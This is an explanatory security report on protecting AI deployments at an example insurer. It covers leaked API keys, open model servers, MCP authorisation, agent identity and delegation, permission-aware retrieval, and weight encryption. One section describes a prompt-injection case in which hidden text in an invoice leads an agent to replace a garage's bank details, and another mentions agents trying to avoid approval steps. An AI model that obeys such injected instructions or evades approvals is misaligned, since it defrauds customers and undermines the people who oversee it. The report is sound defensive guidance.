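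The number of roles grows quickly when access depends on several distinctions. Five types of claim, eight regions and three levels of sensitivity would need up to 120 roles, while one rule comparing three attributes could cover them all. But if the personnel department forgets to record a transfer, the rule will wrongly grant or refuse access. Finding out who can open a particular file is also harder, because someone has to evaluate the rule for every employee. An insurer with one AI assistant could reasonably start with a few roles and add one attribute, whether the claim is assigned to the handler's team.

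### How API keys work and why they leak

A program using an API key sends it with every request. The developer's server looks up the account the key belongs to, checks that the key is still active, and charges the account for the work. These checks don't identify who sent the request. The key works from any computer unless the customer has restricted it to certain network addresses.

Keys leak because programs need them to run, and the quickest way to supply one is to paste it into the code. The code then goes into a repository, a shared store that also keeps every earlier version, so a key deleted from the latest version remains in the history. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that 28% of leaks inside companies were entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste keys while fixing something urgent. GitGuardian also analysed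 what one piece of malware had collected from 6,943 computers and found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine.

Setup guides for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, often show the key written directly into a configuration file, which encourages readers to do the same. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in such files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 still worked when it tested them.

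For its main count, GitGuardian scans new public code on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. It recognises many keys by their format and uses machine learning to help classify the others. In 2025 it found 28.65 million new secrets, 34% more than the year before. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81%. Some of that increase may come from better detection, because GitGuardian added many AI-specific detectors during the year. It also counts keys with distinctive formats without first checking that they work. The company sells tools for finding leaks.

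Its most worrying figure is less open to these doubts. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Many organisations leave a key in place because replacing it can break every program that uses it.

AI developers leak keys too. The security company Wiz examined the firms on the Forbes AI 50 list, and SecurityWeek reports that 65% of those on GitHub had leaked secrets. Wiz searched more deeply than usual, checking deleted copies of repositories, workflow logs and employees' own projects. The 65% includes any firm with at least one verified leak, so it does not measure how much an outsider could have accessed at each one.

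Krebs on Security (2025) reports that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, exposed a key that gave access to unreleased and private models, some apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team and was told to report the matter through the company's bug bounty program. Warning the employee who exposed a key is not enough if nobody is responsible for cancelling it.

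### Replacing keys with short-lived tokens

Workload identity lets a program prove its identity without storing a long-lived secret, so programmers have no permanent key to paste into the code. The platform that started the program, such as a cloud service, can identify it and gives it a signed statement of identity. The program presents this statement to a token service, which checks the signature, looks up what the program may do and issues an access token lasting perhaps 15 minutes. The program sends the token with its requests and gets a new one before it expires. GitGuardian recommends SPIFFE, a framework for such identities, and SPIRE, open-source software that implements it.

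A key that the insurer replaces every 90 days can be usable for 8,640 times as long as a 15-minute token. In practice, the difference is often larger. Most of the working keys that GitGuardian found in 2022 were still usable at least three years later, which is more than 100,000 times as long as the token lasts.

These ratios apply to a credential that someone has copied. An attacker who controls the insurer's server can keep requesting new tokens for as long as he stays there, but he can't take a key away and use it months after the insurer has cleaned the server.

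The model service must also accept such tokens. If a developer accepts only API keys, the insurer can keep its key in a secrets manager, which is a protected store for credentials. It can then send all requests through a gateway that adds the key. The claims application uses a short-lived token to reach the gateway, and the key is stored in one place instead of eight. The insurer has to maintain the gateway, and the assistant stops working whenever the gateway fails. The gateway may seem excessive for one application, but it can also serve every later one, including AI agents, whose permissions need further limits.

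### What a stolen key costs

A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. If a thief used the insurer's key to generate 1 million output tokens a minute at an illustrative price of $25 per million, the insurer would owe $25 a minute, or $36,000 a day, plus any charge for the text the thief sent in.

| What the thief obtains | Minutes of use | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| A 15-minute access token | 15 | $375 |
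| A key with a $2,000 monthly cap that takes effect 10 minutes late | 90 | $2,250 |
| A key that the insurer cancels after a day | 1,440 | $36,000 |
| A key that works for 90 days | 129,600 | $3,240,000 |

The last row is an upper limit, because the insurer would presumably notice the charges sooner. The daily figure is realistic, though. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that a small Mexican company, which usually spent $180 a month on Google's models, was charged $82,314 in 48 hours, or about $41,000 a day. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* adds that the company had three developers and that Google had reportedly offered no reduction. Both accounts rely on a developer's Reddit post.

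Google has since introduced monthly spending caps that customers can set for each project. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* warns that caps take effect about 10 minutes late, the delay shown in the table, and that customers pay for the excess. Ten minutes costs $250 at the illustrative rate. A customer who has no cap and relies on watching the bill may notice the charges much later. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum about a $14,000 charge to a family tyre shop in Brazil, says billing data took 10 hours to appear, a delay that would cost $15,000 at the illustrative rate.

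A cap limits the bill by cutting off the service, so the insurer's own assistant also stops, possibly until the next month. If the insurer keeps testing and live work in separate projects, each with its own key and cap, a key stolen from a test program cannot use up the claims department's allowance. A cap also does not stop a thief from reading stored files if the key gives access to them, and that damage may be done in the first minute.

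Thieves who have no use for a model can resell access to it. HackingPassion (2026), a security blog, describes a marketplace that sells access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below their normal prices. At those discounts, the $36,000 of daily usage in the example would sell for $14,400 to $21,600, and the seller pays nothing for it. According to the blog, the marketplace gets its supply from stolen servers, many of which nobody had to break into.

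### Model servers without a password

An insurer that runs downloaded weights needs a program to load them and answer requests. One popular choice is Ollama, free software that has no built-in authentication. By default, it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting lets other computers connect, and if the machine is reachable from the internet, anyone online can send it requests.

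The largest count comes from SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, the two companies saw Ollama at 175,108 network addresses in 130 countries. But 36% of those addresses appeared only once, and about 23,000 produced most of the observations. Many of the addresses were on home networks, where they often change, so the total may include some machines more than once.

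Four sources give much smaller counts over shorter periods: Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026), and Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*.

| Source | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelOne | Repeated scans over 293 days | 175,108 addresses, about 23,000 of them persistent |
| Censys | Snapshot of one day, September 2025 | 21,100 hosts |
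| LeakIX | Continuous scanning, as of February 2026 | 12,269 servers without authentication |
| insecurestack | Search of the Shodan scanning service, April 2026 | About 25,000 hosts |
| Marr | Hosts with AI-related names, each sent the prompt "Hello" | 1,652 of more than 5,200 answered |

Roughly 10,000 to 25,000 servers are probably visible at any one time. Marr's test gives the strongest evidence that strangers can use them, although servers that did not respond may have been overloaded rather than protected. His sample also depends on names such as "ai" or "llm" in web addresses, so his 31% response rate may not hold for all Ollama servers.

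A stranger who reaches an open server can use its computing power and may be able to copy its models, including versions adapted on private data. If the server is connected to a document search, the stranger can ask for information in the documents with prompts such as SentinelOne's example, "What API keys are mentioned in the codebase?" SentinelOne found that 48% of hosts advertised the ability to call tools, which it considers the most serious risk. This shows that a host's model supports tool calling, but not that anyone has connected a tool to it.

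People are looking for these servers. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) reports that decoy servers run by the security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, mostly reconnaissance. Stevens (2026) found the question in his title, *How many states are there in the United States?*, repeated in his own decoy's logs. He thinks the senders were looking for open models to use, not necessarily to break into.

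Ollama's maintainers have rejected several contributions that would add a password. They argue that customers have different authentication systems, and that a proxy, a separate program in front of the server, can handle any of them. LeakIX calls this negligence, because most people who install the software will never set up a proxy. It points out that the databases Redis, MongoDB and Elasticsearch all started out open and changed their defaults after attackers wiped or stole data from thousands of servers.

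The maintainers are right that a proxy works, and Ollama's default is safer than MongoDB's was because the user has to change a setting before outsiders can connect. Ollama could require a password when the user changes that setting, without affecting anyone who uses it on one machine. Redis now refuses outside connections unless the owner explicitly allows them. Authentication would also protect owners who are slow to install updates. LeakIX estimates that about 1,000 of the servers it found have a known flaw from 2024 that lets any visitor take full control.

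The insurer should restrict access to its model server now rather than wait for a new default. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) recommends letting the server accept only local connections where possible, keeping its port off the public internet, and putting remote access behind an authenticated proxy or a virtual private network. The insurer can then allow only the claims application to call the model and have staff sign in to the application.

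### Missing access controls at breached companies

The most quoted statistic on this subject comes from IBM's annual breach survey. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92% of organisations that had suffered a breach of an AI model or application lacked proper AI access controls. The survey covered 602 organisations, all of which had suffered some kind of breach. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that 21% of them, or about 126, had an AI-related breach, so the 92% amounts to about 116 organisations. The year before, IBM (2025) reported a figure of 97% among the 13% of 600 organisations, or about 78, that had such a breach. The apparent improvement from 97% to 92% could easily be due to chance or a difference between the two samples.

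The 92% should be compared with the figure for all 602 organisations, 60% of which did not use access controls on AI models and data. If the two questions measured the same thing, about 10 of the 241 organisations with controls had an AI-related breach (4%), compared with about 116 of the 361 without them (32%). This large difference fits the view that access controls help.

IBM's survey does not prove that inadequate access controls lead to AI breaches. An organisation that has just suffered an AI breach may judge its controls inadequate for that reason, and organisations that are careful about access probably do many other things well. Emerging Europe notes that the sample is non-statistical, the answers are self-reported, and IBM sells identity products. The survey counts role-based access and multifactor authentication as access controls, so it cannot show which matters more. It also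 found that only 46% of organisations secured the credentials of machines and agents in their AI work.

### What the developer can do

Developers can limit the damage from a stolen key even if the customer does nothing. A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens an account can use in a minute, and the service rejects anything above it. If the insurer's limit were 50,000 output tokens a minute, enough for about fifty letters of 1,000 tokens each, the thief in the earlier example could run up $1,800 a day instead of $36,000. But a tight limit would also block some legitimate requests when demand rises, such as after a hailstorm, when hundreds of handlers may need the assistant at once.

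Developers usually raise limits for customers they have reason to trust. Google moves accounts to higher tiers as they get older and spend more. A user's post on its forum, *Gemini API 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED*, mentions monthly caps of $250 and $2,000 for the first two paid tiers. Lower limits restrain new accounts opened with stolen cards, but higher limits make established customers' keys the most valuable to steal. An insurer should ask for a limit that fits its busiest day, even if the developer offers more.

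Defaults matter at least as much, as Google's API keys showed. For more than a decade, Google told developers that API keys for services such as Maps were not secret and could go in a web page's public code. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, explains that this advice became dangerous because enabling the API for Gemini, Google's AI model, could give existing keys in the same project access to it without warning. A visitor could then copy the key from the web page, read files the site's owner had uploaded to Gemini, and run up the owner's bill.

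Leon's company, Truffle Security, searched a public archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 working keys with this access, including some of Google's. When the company reported the problem, Google first replied that the behaviour was intended, but reclassified it as a bug a week later after seeing examples from its own websites. Google has since said that new keys created in its AI Studio will work only with Gemini by default, and that it will block any leaked keys it finds and notify their owners. According to the Brazilian victim's post, Google also gave customers a deadline of 19 June 2026, nine days after the family lost its money, to restrict their existing keys.

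Customers could always have restricted their keys, and Google's console warned about unrestricted ones. But Google had told customers the keys were harmless and then changed what the keys could do, and only Google could have prevented the resulting problem for everyone.

A customer can try to copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights by sending it millions of prompts and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Rate limits for each account do little to stop this, because someone who wants 10 million answers in 30 days can open 1,000 accounts and send only about 333 prompts a day from each.

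The developer therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment cards or network addresses, batches of accounts created together, and prompts that differ by only a few words. The NSA and its partners recommend watching for high-frequency or repetitive inputs and for attempts to aggregate a model's responses. Innocent customers can also show these signs. The insurer's handlers might all share one network address and send nearly identical requests about hail damage, so a developer that suspends accounts automatically needs to give customers a quick way to appeal. This monitoring also requires the developer to keep information about customers' prompts, and the insurer may have good reason to minimise how much is kept.

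### Checking who the customer is

A developer can require proof of identity before granting access to a model's most sensitive capabilities. A model that finds security holes, for example, is useful to both defenders and attackers, and the prompt alone often does not show which of them wrote it. A business might provide its registration, a named contact and an explanation of its intended use, while an individual might provide a government document and a live photograph. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos to security researchers, a decision that the software blogger Simon Willison said "sounds necessary to me".

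The privacy objection is that the developer would hold identity documents alongside some of the most revealing things people write. A breach could then connect a named person to questions about an illness, a crime or a government. Journalists and dissidents might stop using the service even without a breach. A developer can reduce the risk by having a separate company check the documents and return only a yes or no, and by deleting the documents afterwards. Some risk remains because someone still has to see the documents.

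Identity checks also exclude people who have no document the developer accepts or who live in countries it does not serve. An independent researcher may struggle to prove a professional need that a large bank can show with a letter. If access to a model that is strong at security work depends on such proof, the organisations least able to defend themselves may get it last. These objections are strong enough to rule out checks for ordinary uses such as summarising a repair estimate. They are weaker where a single misuse could seriously harm many people, provided the developer publishes its criteria and lets applicants appeal.

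Identity checks are only as reliable as the credentials the developer issues afterwards. Marr tested open Ollama servers and found 518 models that passed requests on to commercial models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Anyone who found one of those servers could use the owner's account, and the requests would look to the developer as if they came from a legitimate customer. A stolen key is more valuable if the developer has verified its owner for a sensitive capability. It would make sense to issue such customers short-lived tokens that work only from their approved systems, and to refuse permanent API keys for those capabilities.

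## Giving AI agents an identity and limited permissions

An AI agent opens files and changes records in other systems, so it needs credentials for them. The quickest way to supply these is to let the agent use an existing account. At the insurer, this could be the login of the claims handler who starts the agent, or a service account, which is meant for programs and which several of them may share.

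If the agent signs in as the handler, the claims system logs everything it does under her name. If a customer's bank details are then changed, an investigator cannot tell whether the handler typed the new number or the agent copied it from a forged letter, and the handler cannot prove that it was the agent. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the institute's security specialists, describes sharing logins with agents as already common. An insurer handles both payments and health data, and the post warns that the practice does particular harm in these areas, where an organisation needs evidence that stops whoever took an action from later denying it.

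The login also gives the agent far more permissions than its task needs. The handler may be able to approve payments of up to $10,000 and email any customer, but an agent summarising one file needs to do neither.

With a shared service account, the log does not identify any person, and the account needs access to every handler's files because it serves every handler. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. If several agents share one key, the insurer cannot cancel it for one agent without stopping the others.

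A safer arrangement gives the agent its own identity and lets it act for a named person with only some of that person's permissions. Engineers call this delegation.

### One request, from consent to the tool

OAuth is a standard that lets a program use a service on a person's behalf without learning their password. An authorisation server issues the program an access token with limited permissions. At the insurer, this server could be part of the identity provider that staff already use. SPIFFE, the framework for program identities that can replace stored API keys, establishes which program is making a request. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the standards that could work for agents.

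Suppose the handler asks the agent to enter a repair estimate in a claim record. The request could go as follows:

1. The insurer's platform starts the agent, checks which program is running and where, and issues it a short-lived SPIFFE identity.
2. The agent sends the handler's browser to the authorisation server. She signs in with her passkey and sees a page naming the agent and the permissions it wants, which are to read and update the claims assigned to her. She approves.
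3. The server returns a one-time code through her browser, and the agent trades the code for an access token. Before the handler signed in, the agent had generated a random secret and sent the server only a hash of it. It now has to reveal the secret, so a thief who intercepted the code cannot use it.
4. The token names the handler as the person and the agent as the program acting for her. The agent presents this token and its own identity to the server and asks for a second token that works only with the claims-record tool. This step is called token exchange.
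5. The agent sends the second token to the tool with the estimate. The tool checks the server's signature, the expiry time, the permission, and whether the token is meant for this tool. It then applies its own rules on whether this handler may change this claim.
6. The tool updates the record and logs both names.

The two tokens might contain the following, with illustrative lifetimes:

| Field | First token | Token after exchange |
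|---|---|---|
| Person | The handler | The handler |
| Program acting for her | Claims agent | Claims agent |
| Where it works | The insurer's agent platform | Claims-record tool only |
| Permission | Read and update her assigned claims | Update one claim record |
| Lifetime | 15 minutes | 2 minutes |

Token exchange does not narrow permissions automatically. The server can issue a second token as broad as the first, so the insurer has to write a policy that refuses broad requests. The tool also has to check both the handler's name and the agent's. If the handler may approve $10,000 and the agent $500, the agent should get the lower limit when it acts for her. A tool that checks only the handler's name would let the agent approve $10,000.

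This sequence also assumes the handler is at her desk to approve the request. An agent that works through claims overnight has nobody to ask, and an agent that hands part of a job to another agent needs a standard way to pass on only some of its permissions. The insurer can build its own tools to handle both cases, but an outside supplier's tool may not accept the resulting tokens.

### Authorisation rules in the Model Context Protocol

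The insurer would probably connect its agent to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which uses OAuth for authorisation. The agent's software is the client, and it reaches tools through MCP servers. The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026, and its maintainers plan the next for 30 March 2027.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. Servers that clients reach over the web "should" follow its rules if they support authorisation. A server that communicates directly with a client on the same computer instead takes its credentials from the program's environment, which in practice often means an API key in a settings file.

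Where a server does use authorisation, it refuses any client without a token and sends the client the address of a document listing the authorisation servers it trusts. The client must name the MCP server it wants to use whenever it requests a token, and the MCP server must check that the token was meant for it and reject any other. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, considers confusion over a token's intended recipient the most common exploit in live systems. Without the check, a malicious weather tool could use the token an agent sent it to access the claims database, if both trusted the same identity provider.

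The rule depends on the authorisation server. The client must name its target even if the authorisation server ignores the name, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that tokens are bound to one recipient only when the authorisation server supports this binding.

An MCP server must not pass the client's token on to another service. If the insurer's document tool fetches files from a cloud store, the tool needs a separate token from the store's authorisation server. If an attacker then breaks into the document tool, the store would not accept any handler's token stolen from it.

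This ban can create another problem, because the store may now receive only the document tool's identity and not the handler's. If the tool signs in to the store with one account that can read everything, the confused deputy problem recurs at the tool, which could fetch documents the handler isn't allowed to read. To prevent this, the tool has to apply the handler's permissions itself or obtain a token that still identifies her.

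MCP calls permissions "scopes". A server should tell the client which scopes a request needs, and the client can then ask for any it lacks. The agent could start with permission to read and request permission to write only when it has an estimate to record. But if the server doesn't specify the scopes, the client should ask for every scope the server lists, so a tool provider that carelessly lists too many can defeat least privilege. Clients also keep earlier scopes when they request new ones, so an agent's permissions can grow over a long session.

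In their August 2026 roadmap, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers acknowledge that its authorisation assumes a person is approving access in a browser, while more and more callers are agents running in the cloud with no user present. They plan to standardise agent identity and delegation using existing methods, including token exchange.

Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an optional extension that removes some of the browser approvals by letting a company's security team decide centrally which tools its staff can reach, instead of having employees approve each one. The insurer's identity provider issues a signed grant, which, according to the software company Archestra, names the user, the client acting on her behalf, the target and the allowed scopes. The tool's authorisation server checks the grant and exchanges it for an access token. Anthropic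 instructs tool providers to check the grant's signature, expiry time and identifier. Checking the identifier helps prevent someone from using the same grant twice.

Central control makes it easier to remove a tool from everyone at once, but it also spreads an administrator's mistake to everyone, with no consent page where a handler might notice it. The maintainers now call the extension stable, but it has had little time to be tested in practice. In July, the OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop* (2026) described tests, still being planned, to establish which authorisation features worked at enterprise scale.

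### How many MCP servers require authentication

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, 2026) identified 7,973 live servers and found that 40.55% of them, about 3,230, exposed tools without authentication. Some may be open on purpose, since a tool that searches public documentation, for example, doesn't need a login.

*The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, which reports a scan by the security company Wiz, found that about 70% of the exposed servers studied showed their full list of tools to an anonymous caller. About 42% returned real data when called, and about 10% exposed a sensitive system behind them. Nearly all still accepted the protocol's first version, which predates MCP's authorisation rules. Goldberg's earlier and smaller study, *Exposing the Unseen*, found 1,862 exposed servers and checked 119 by hand, all of which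 listed their tools without authentication. The two studies selected servers in different ways, so comparing their percentages does not show whether security has improved.

Servers with authentication also have flaws. Zhou tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. The most common affected 96.6% of the servers and involved dynamic client registration, which lets an unknown program register itself with an authorisation server. Many of the flaws could lead to data leaks or account takeover. Flaws in dynamic registration may be less common among the servers Zhou could not test, because servers that accept unknown programs are presumably easier for an outsider to test. The July version of MCP discourages dynamic registration and keeps it only for compatibility with older systems.

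### Document search that respects permissions

The document search behind the insurer's assistant can leak files even if every access token is correct. The search software splits files into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the results in an index. When a handler asks a question, the software searches the index for the passages closest in meaning. The index is a copy of the files, but it lacks their original permissions unless the software copies those too.

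If the index ignores permissions, handlers can read one another's medical claims through the assistant, and the document store may log only a routine read by the indexing program. Telling the model to keep medical matters confidential is a poor substitute for access control, because the passages are already in the prompt and a reworded question may lead the model to reveal them.

Permission-aware search records which people or groups may read each passage, and removes forbidden passages before the model sees them. The results depend on whether the software checks permissions before or after it picks the most relevant passages. Suppose the handler may open 5% of the files, and the software picks the 20 passages closest to her query before checking her permissions. If permission is unrelated to relevance, only one passage will remain on average, and the assistant may wrongly report that the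 files contain no answer. If the software checks permissions first, it finds the 20 closest passages among those she may read.

Copied permissions also go out of date. If the insurer copies them every night, a handler who leaves the medical team in the morning can still search the team's files until that night's copy. The insurer can prevent this by checking the 20 selected passages against the permissions in the original store before they enter the prompt, but this adds 20 checks to each question.

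If the assistant saves a summary of a medical report and reuses it for another handler, it can reveal restricted facts to someone who isn't allowed to read the report. The summary should be available only to people who may read every document it draws on. Fine-tuning on restricted files is worse, because a model's weights have no separate permissions for each fact they contain. The insurer should keep restricted files in the search index and out of the training data for any model that serves all its staff.

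Even a search that follows the original permissions correctly will repeat any mistakes in them. A folder of medical reports that someone opened to all staff years ago may have gone unnoticed because nobody knew where to look, but an assistant can find it in seconds. The insurer therefore needs to review its widely shared folders before connecting them to the assistant.

Booth and colleagues exclude retrieval-augmented generation from their proposed project, so NIST's work on agent identity may not help much with such systems. But they do ask how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. Ten files that a handler is allowed to read individually can together reveal something she should not know, and no check on individual files will detect this.

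### When a correctly identified agent obeys an attacker

Suppose a repair invoice contains hidden instructions to replace the garage's bank details with a fraudster's. If the agent follows them, every check passes, because the agent's identity is genuine, its token is valid for the claims-record tool, and the handler agreed that it could update records. The tool then makes the change. OAuth confirms that a grant is valid, but as Dissanayaka writes, "It does not tell you the agent should have wanted it."

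If the tool enforces permissions, a token that lets the agent enter an estimate but not change bank details stops this attack, even if the model follows the hidden text. A rule in the system prompt against changing bank details is much weaker, because the model may follow the hidden text instead.

An agent that makes payments needs a limit on its total spending as well as on each payment. With limits of $500 a payment and $5,000 a day, an attack can cost at most $5,000 before someone reviews the day's payments. With only the $500 limit, the total loss is not capped, since an agent could make hundreds of payments in an hour.

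An approval step works only if the person approving sees what will actually happen. The payment system should display the payee, account and amount from its own records, because an agent that has followed an injected instruction may also describe the payment misleadingly. Approval also becomes less useful when requests are frequent. If an agent handled 30 claims a day, with 40 lookups and one payment per claim, requiring approval for every action would produce 1,230 requests a day, and the claims handler would soon approve them without reading. Requiring approval only for payments would reduce this to 30.

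NIST compares this consent fatigue to attacks in which a thief sends sign-in requests to a victim's phone until they accept one. Its post mentions a possible remedy, which is to have the user approve a plan for the whole task in advance. It adds that an agent that can ask the user for more information can also use that ability to ask for passwords, which MCP's guidance warns against.

Token expiry protects less against prompt injection than against token theft. An agent can act on hidden instructions within seconds, well before a two-minute token expires. Expiry does help if the agent reads a malicious document after finishing the task, because it no longer has permission to change the earlier claim.

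### The Five Eyes recommendations

The agencies' May 2026 guidance divides its advice by stage. The design advice is mainly for developers, the development advice is for developers and vendors, and the advice on deployment and operation is for vendors and operators.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want developers to give each agent a distinct identity at the design stage, with its own keys or certificates. A trusted registry would list every approved agent and the roles it may perform. The organisation would regularly compare the registry with the agents running and refuse access to any unlisted ones. The insurer would also discover through this check any agent that a department had set up without telling anyone.

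The agencies recommend mutual TLS for every call between agents or from an agent to a service, so that both programs prove their identity before they exchange data. Mutual TLS alone does not ensure non-repudiation, although the agencies say it does. It proves who is at each end of a connection but leaves no signed record of each instruction that a third party could check later. The agencies separately advise signing authorised commands, which comes closer to providing that evidence.

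Their advice on permissions is stricter than the rules most companies apply to their staff. Credentials should expire when the job is done, and a high-impact action should require a credential issued just for it. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or delegate work without approval, unless there is an explicit expiry time and a record of who granted what.

The guidance also tells organisations to check permission at every request. It describes a customer-support agent with a scheduling component from another company, which received broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on its earlier authorisation to reach account functions. Poor separation between systems then lets the attacker move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

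Constant checking adds delay and makes every agent depend on the central service that makes these decisions. If each check took 20 milliseconds, for example, an agent making 50 calls would spend one extra second on them, which a claims handler would barely notice. But if the central service failed, every agent would have to stop. The agencies advise that agents stop and escalate to a person when they are uncertain, and the insurer would need enough staff to take over the work.

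The agencies say that people, rather than the agent, must decide in advance which actions need approval. They want approval required for actions where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as deleting important records, and want a person to review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. They also recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and giving them little access and autonomy at first before expanding either.

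The guidance doesn't rank these measures or estimate what they cost. An insurer with one agent could reasonably begin by giving it a separate identity and narrow permissions set in the tools, requiring approval for payments, and keeping logs the agent cannot change. Some other suggestions offer less certain protection. For example, requiring several agents to agree on an action may not help if they are built on the same model, because a document that misleads one may mislead the others.

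### NIST's project and the argument over new identity systems

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems with commercial products, published the concept paper in February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. The NCCoE asked, among other things, how to identify an agent, how to cancel its keys, and how to grant least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses.

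The planned project would cover agents inside a company and, at least initially, exclude those from untrusted outside sources. It would cover the insurer's claims agent but not a customer's personal agent that files a claim. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with a working example, but the guide is not yet finished. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows that the centre has released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously.

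The NIST specialists favour extending existing standards. They argue that shared logins, permanent keys and excessive access are old problems that agents make worse, and that OAuth and SPIFFE already offer remedies. Newer additions fill some of the gaps. For example, Rich Authorization Requests let a program ask for permission to make one particular payment, while an ordinary scope might allow payments in general. This approach also lets a company use the identity provider, logs and skills it already has. A new system would be of little use until thousands of tool providers supported it.

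Several respondents think this is inadequate. Aegis Labs (2026) told NIST that systems designed for people and service accounts do not fit autonomous agents well, and it considers agents a third class of actor that needs its own authorisation model. In a comment on NIST's post, one reader argued that an agent can change tools, delegate work or find another route to its goal, so each step can be validly authorised while the steps together depart from what the user intended. A commenter from the company Hushmesh argued that when an agent crosses between organisations, everyone who accepts it has to trust all the administrators, keys and infrastructure behind its identity.

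Responses to a separate NIST request about agent security fall between these positions. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the foundation but incomplete for agents. Respondents who wanted agents to have their own verifiable credentials included Okta, which sells identity software, and GoDaddy, which proposed a naming service for agents based on internet domains. Many participants on both sides sell identity products and would profit from whichever approach NIST adopts.

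The objection about changing intentions is the stronger one, but a new form of identity would not answer it. Even if the insurer knows which agent is asking, it still has to decide whether changing bank details is part of the task of recording an estimate. That requires more precise permissions and checks on individual actions, both of which can be added to OAuth. The argument for a new system is better when agents from different companies interact without a shared identity provider, a case NIST has postponed. If an insurer waited for a new system, an agent working only inside that company would keep using a borrowed login until then.

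### What the developer, tool provider and deployer must do

The table combines the MCP rules and the agencies' advice with the duties that follow from the insurer's example.

| Task | Model developer | Tool provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist injected instructions | Train and test the model against them; disclose known weaknesses | Describe tools plainly and check what they return | Limit what a successful attack can do |
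| Identify the agent | No direct task | Accept and log the agent's identity as well as the user's | Register each agent, name its owner and remove it when it retires |
| Limit permissions | No direct task | Offer narrow scopes and enforce them on every request | Choose the scopes and spending limits |
| Handle tokens | No direct task | Reject tokens meant for other servers and never pass tokens on | Set short lifetimes and cancel access when needed |
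| Require approval | Test whether the model tries to avoid approval steps | Hold the action until approval arrives | Decide which actions need approval and who gives it |
| Search documents | No direct task | Apply the user's permissions to every search | Correct the permissions on the original files |

Whoever writes the agent's software, called the client in MCP, must name the intended server in each token request, store tokens safely, and check that a sign-in response came from the expected authorisation server. The vendor, which may be the model developer, writes the client for a finished product. The insurer writes it if it uses an API or runs downloaded weights.

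If the insurer builds its own claims-record tool, it also takes on the tool provider's duties. If it uses someone else's tool, it can check two of those duties before connecting any claims data by calling the tool with no token, and then with a valid token meant for a different tool. The provider's server should refuse both requests.

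## Protecting model weights in storage and delivery

A developer that sells access to a secret model has to stop the weight files from leaving its systems, while an insurer that runs published weights mainly has to make sure nobody alters them.

### Encrypting a large model with short keys

The NSA and its partners advise organisations to encrypt weights at rest and keep the encryption keys in a hardware security module (HSM). HSMs handle keys and short messages well, but passing a 200 GB model through one whenever a server starts would be far too slow. Engineers avoid this with envelope encryption, in which the server encrypts the model with ordinary keys, called data keys, and the HSM encrypts, or "wraps", only the data keys.

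Suppose the insurer splits a 200 GB model into 40 parts of 5 GB each:

1. The server generates a random 32-byte data key for each part and encrypts the part with it.
2. It sends the 40 data keys to the HSM over an encrypted connection. The HSM wraps them with a master key that never leaves the device, and returns the wrapped keys.
3. The server stores each wrapped key beside its part and erases the unwrapped ones.
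4. When a server needs to load the model, it proves its identity to the HSM and sends the wrapped keys. The HSM checks that this server has permission, unwraps the keys and returns them, and the server decrypts the parts into its memory.

A thief who steals the disk gets 200 GB of unreadable data and 40 unreadable keys.

To change the master key, the insurer has the HSM unwrap the 40 data keys and wrap them again with the new master key. This changes only 1,280 bytes of keys, and the 200 GB model does not need to be re-encrypted. For a single copy, this saves only a few minutes, assuming a server can re-encrypt 1 GB a second. It matters more to a developer with copies on hundreds of servers.

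A new master key does not help if a data key has leaked, because the data key still decrypts its part. The insurer then has to re-encrypt that part with a new data key, and the thief can still read any copy he already took. Old backups contain keys wrapped with the old master key, so the insurer has to rewrap those keys before it destroys that master key, or it will lose the backups.

If each part has its own key, one leaked key exposes only a fortieth of the model. The benefit is limited in practice because a server needs all 40 keys to run the model, so whoever controls the server gets them all. AES-GCM, a common encryption method, also requires splitting the 200 GB model because it can process at most about 68 GB in one operation.

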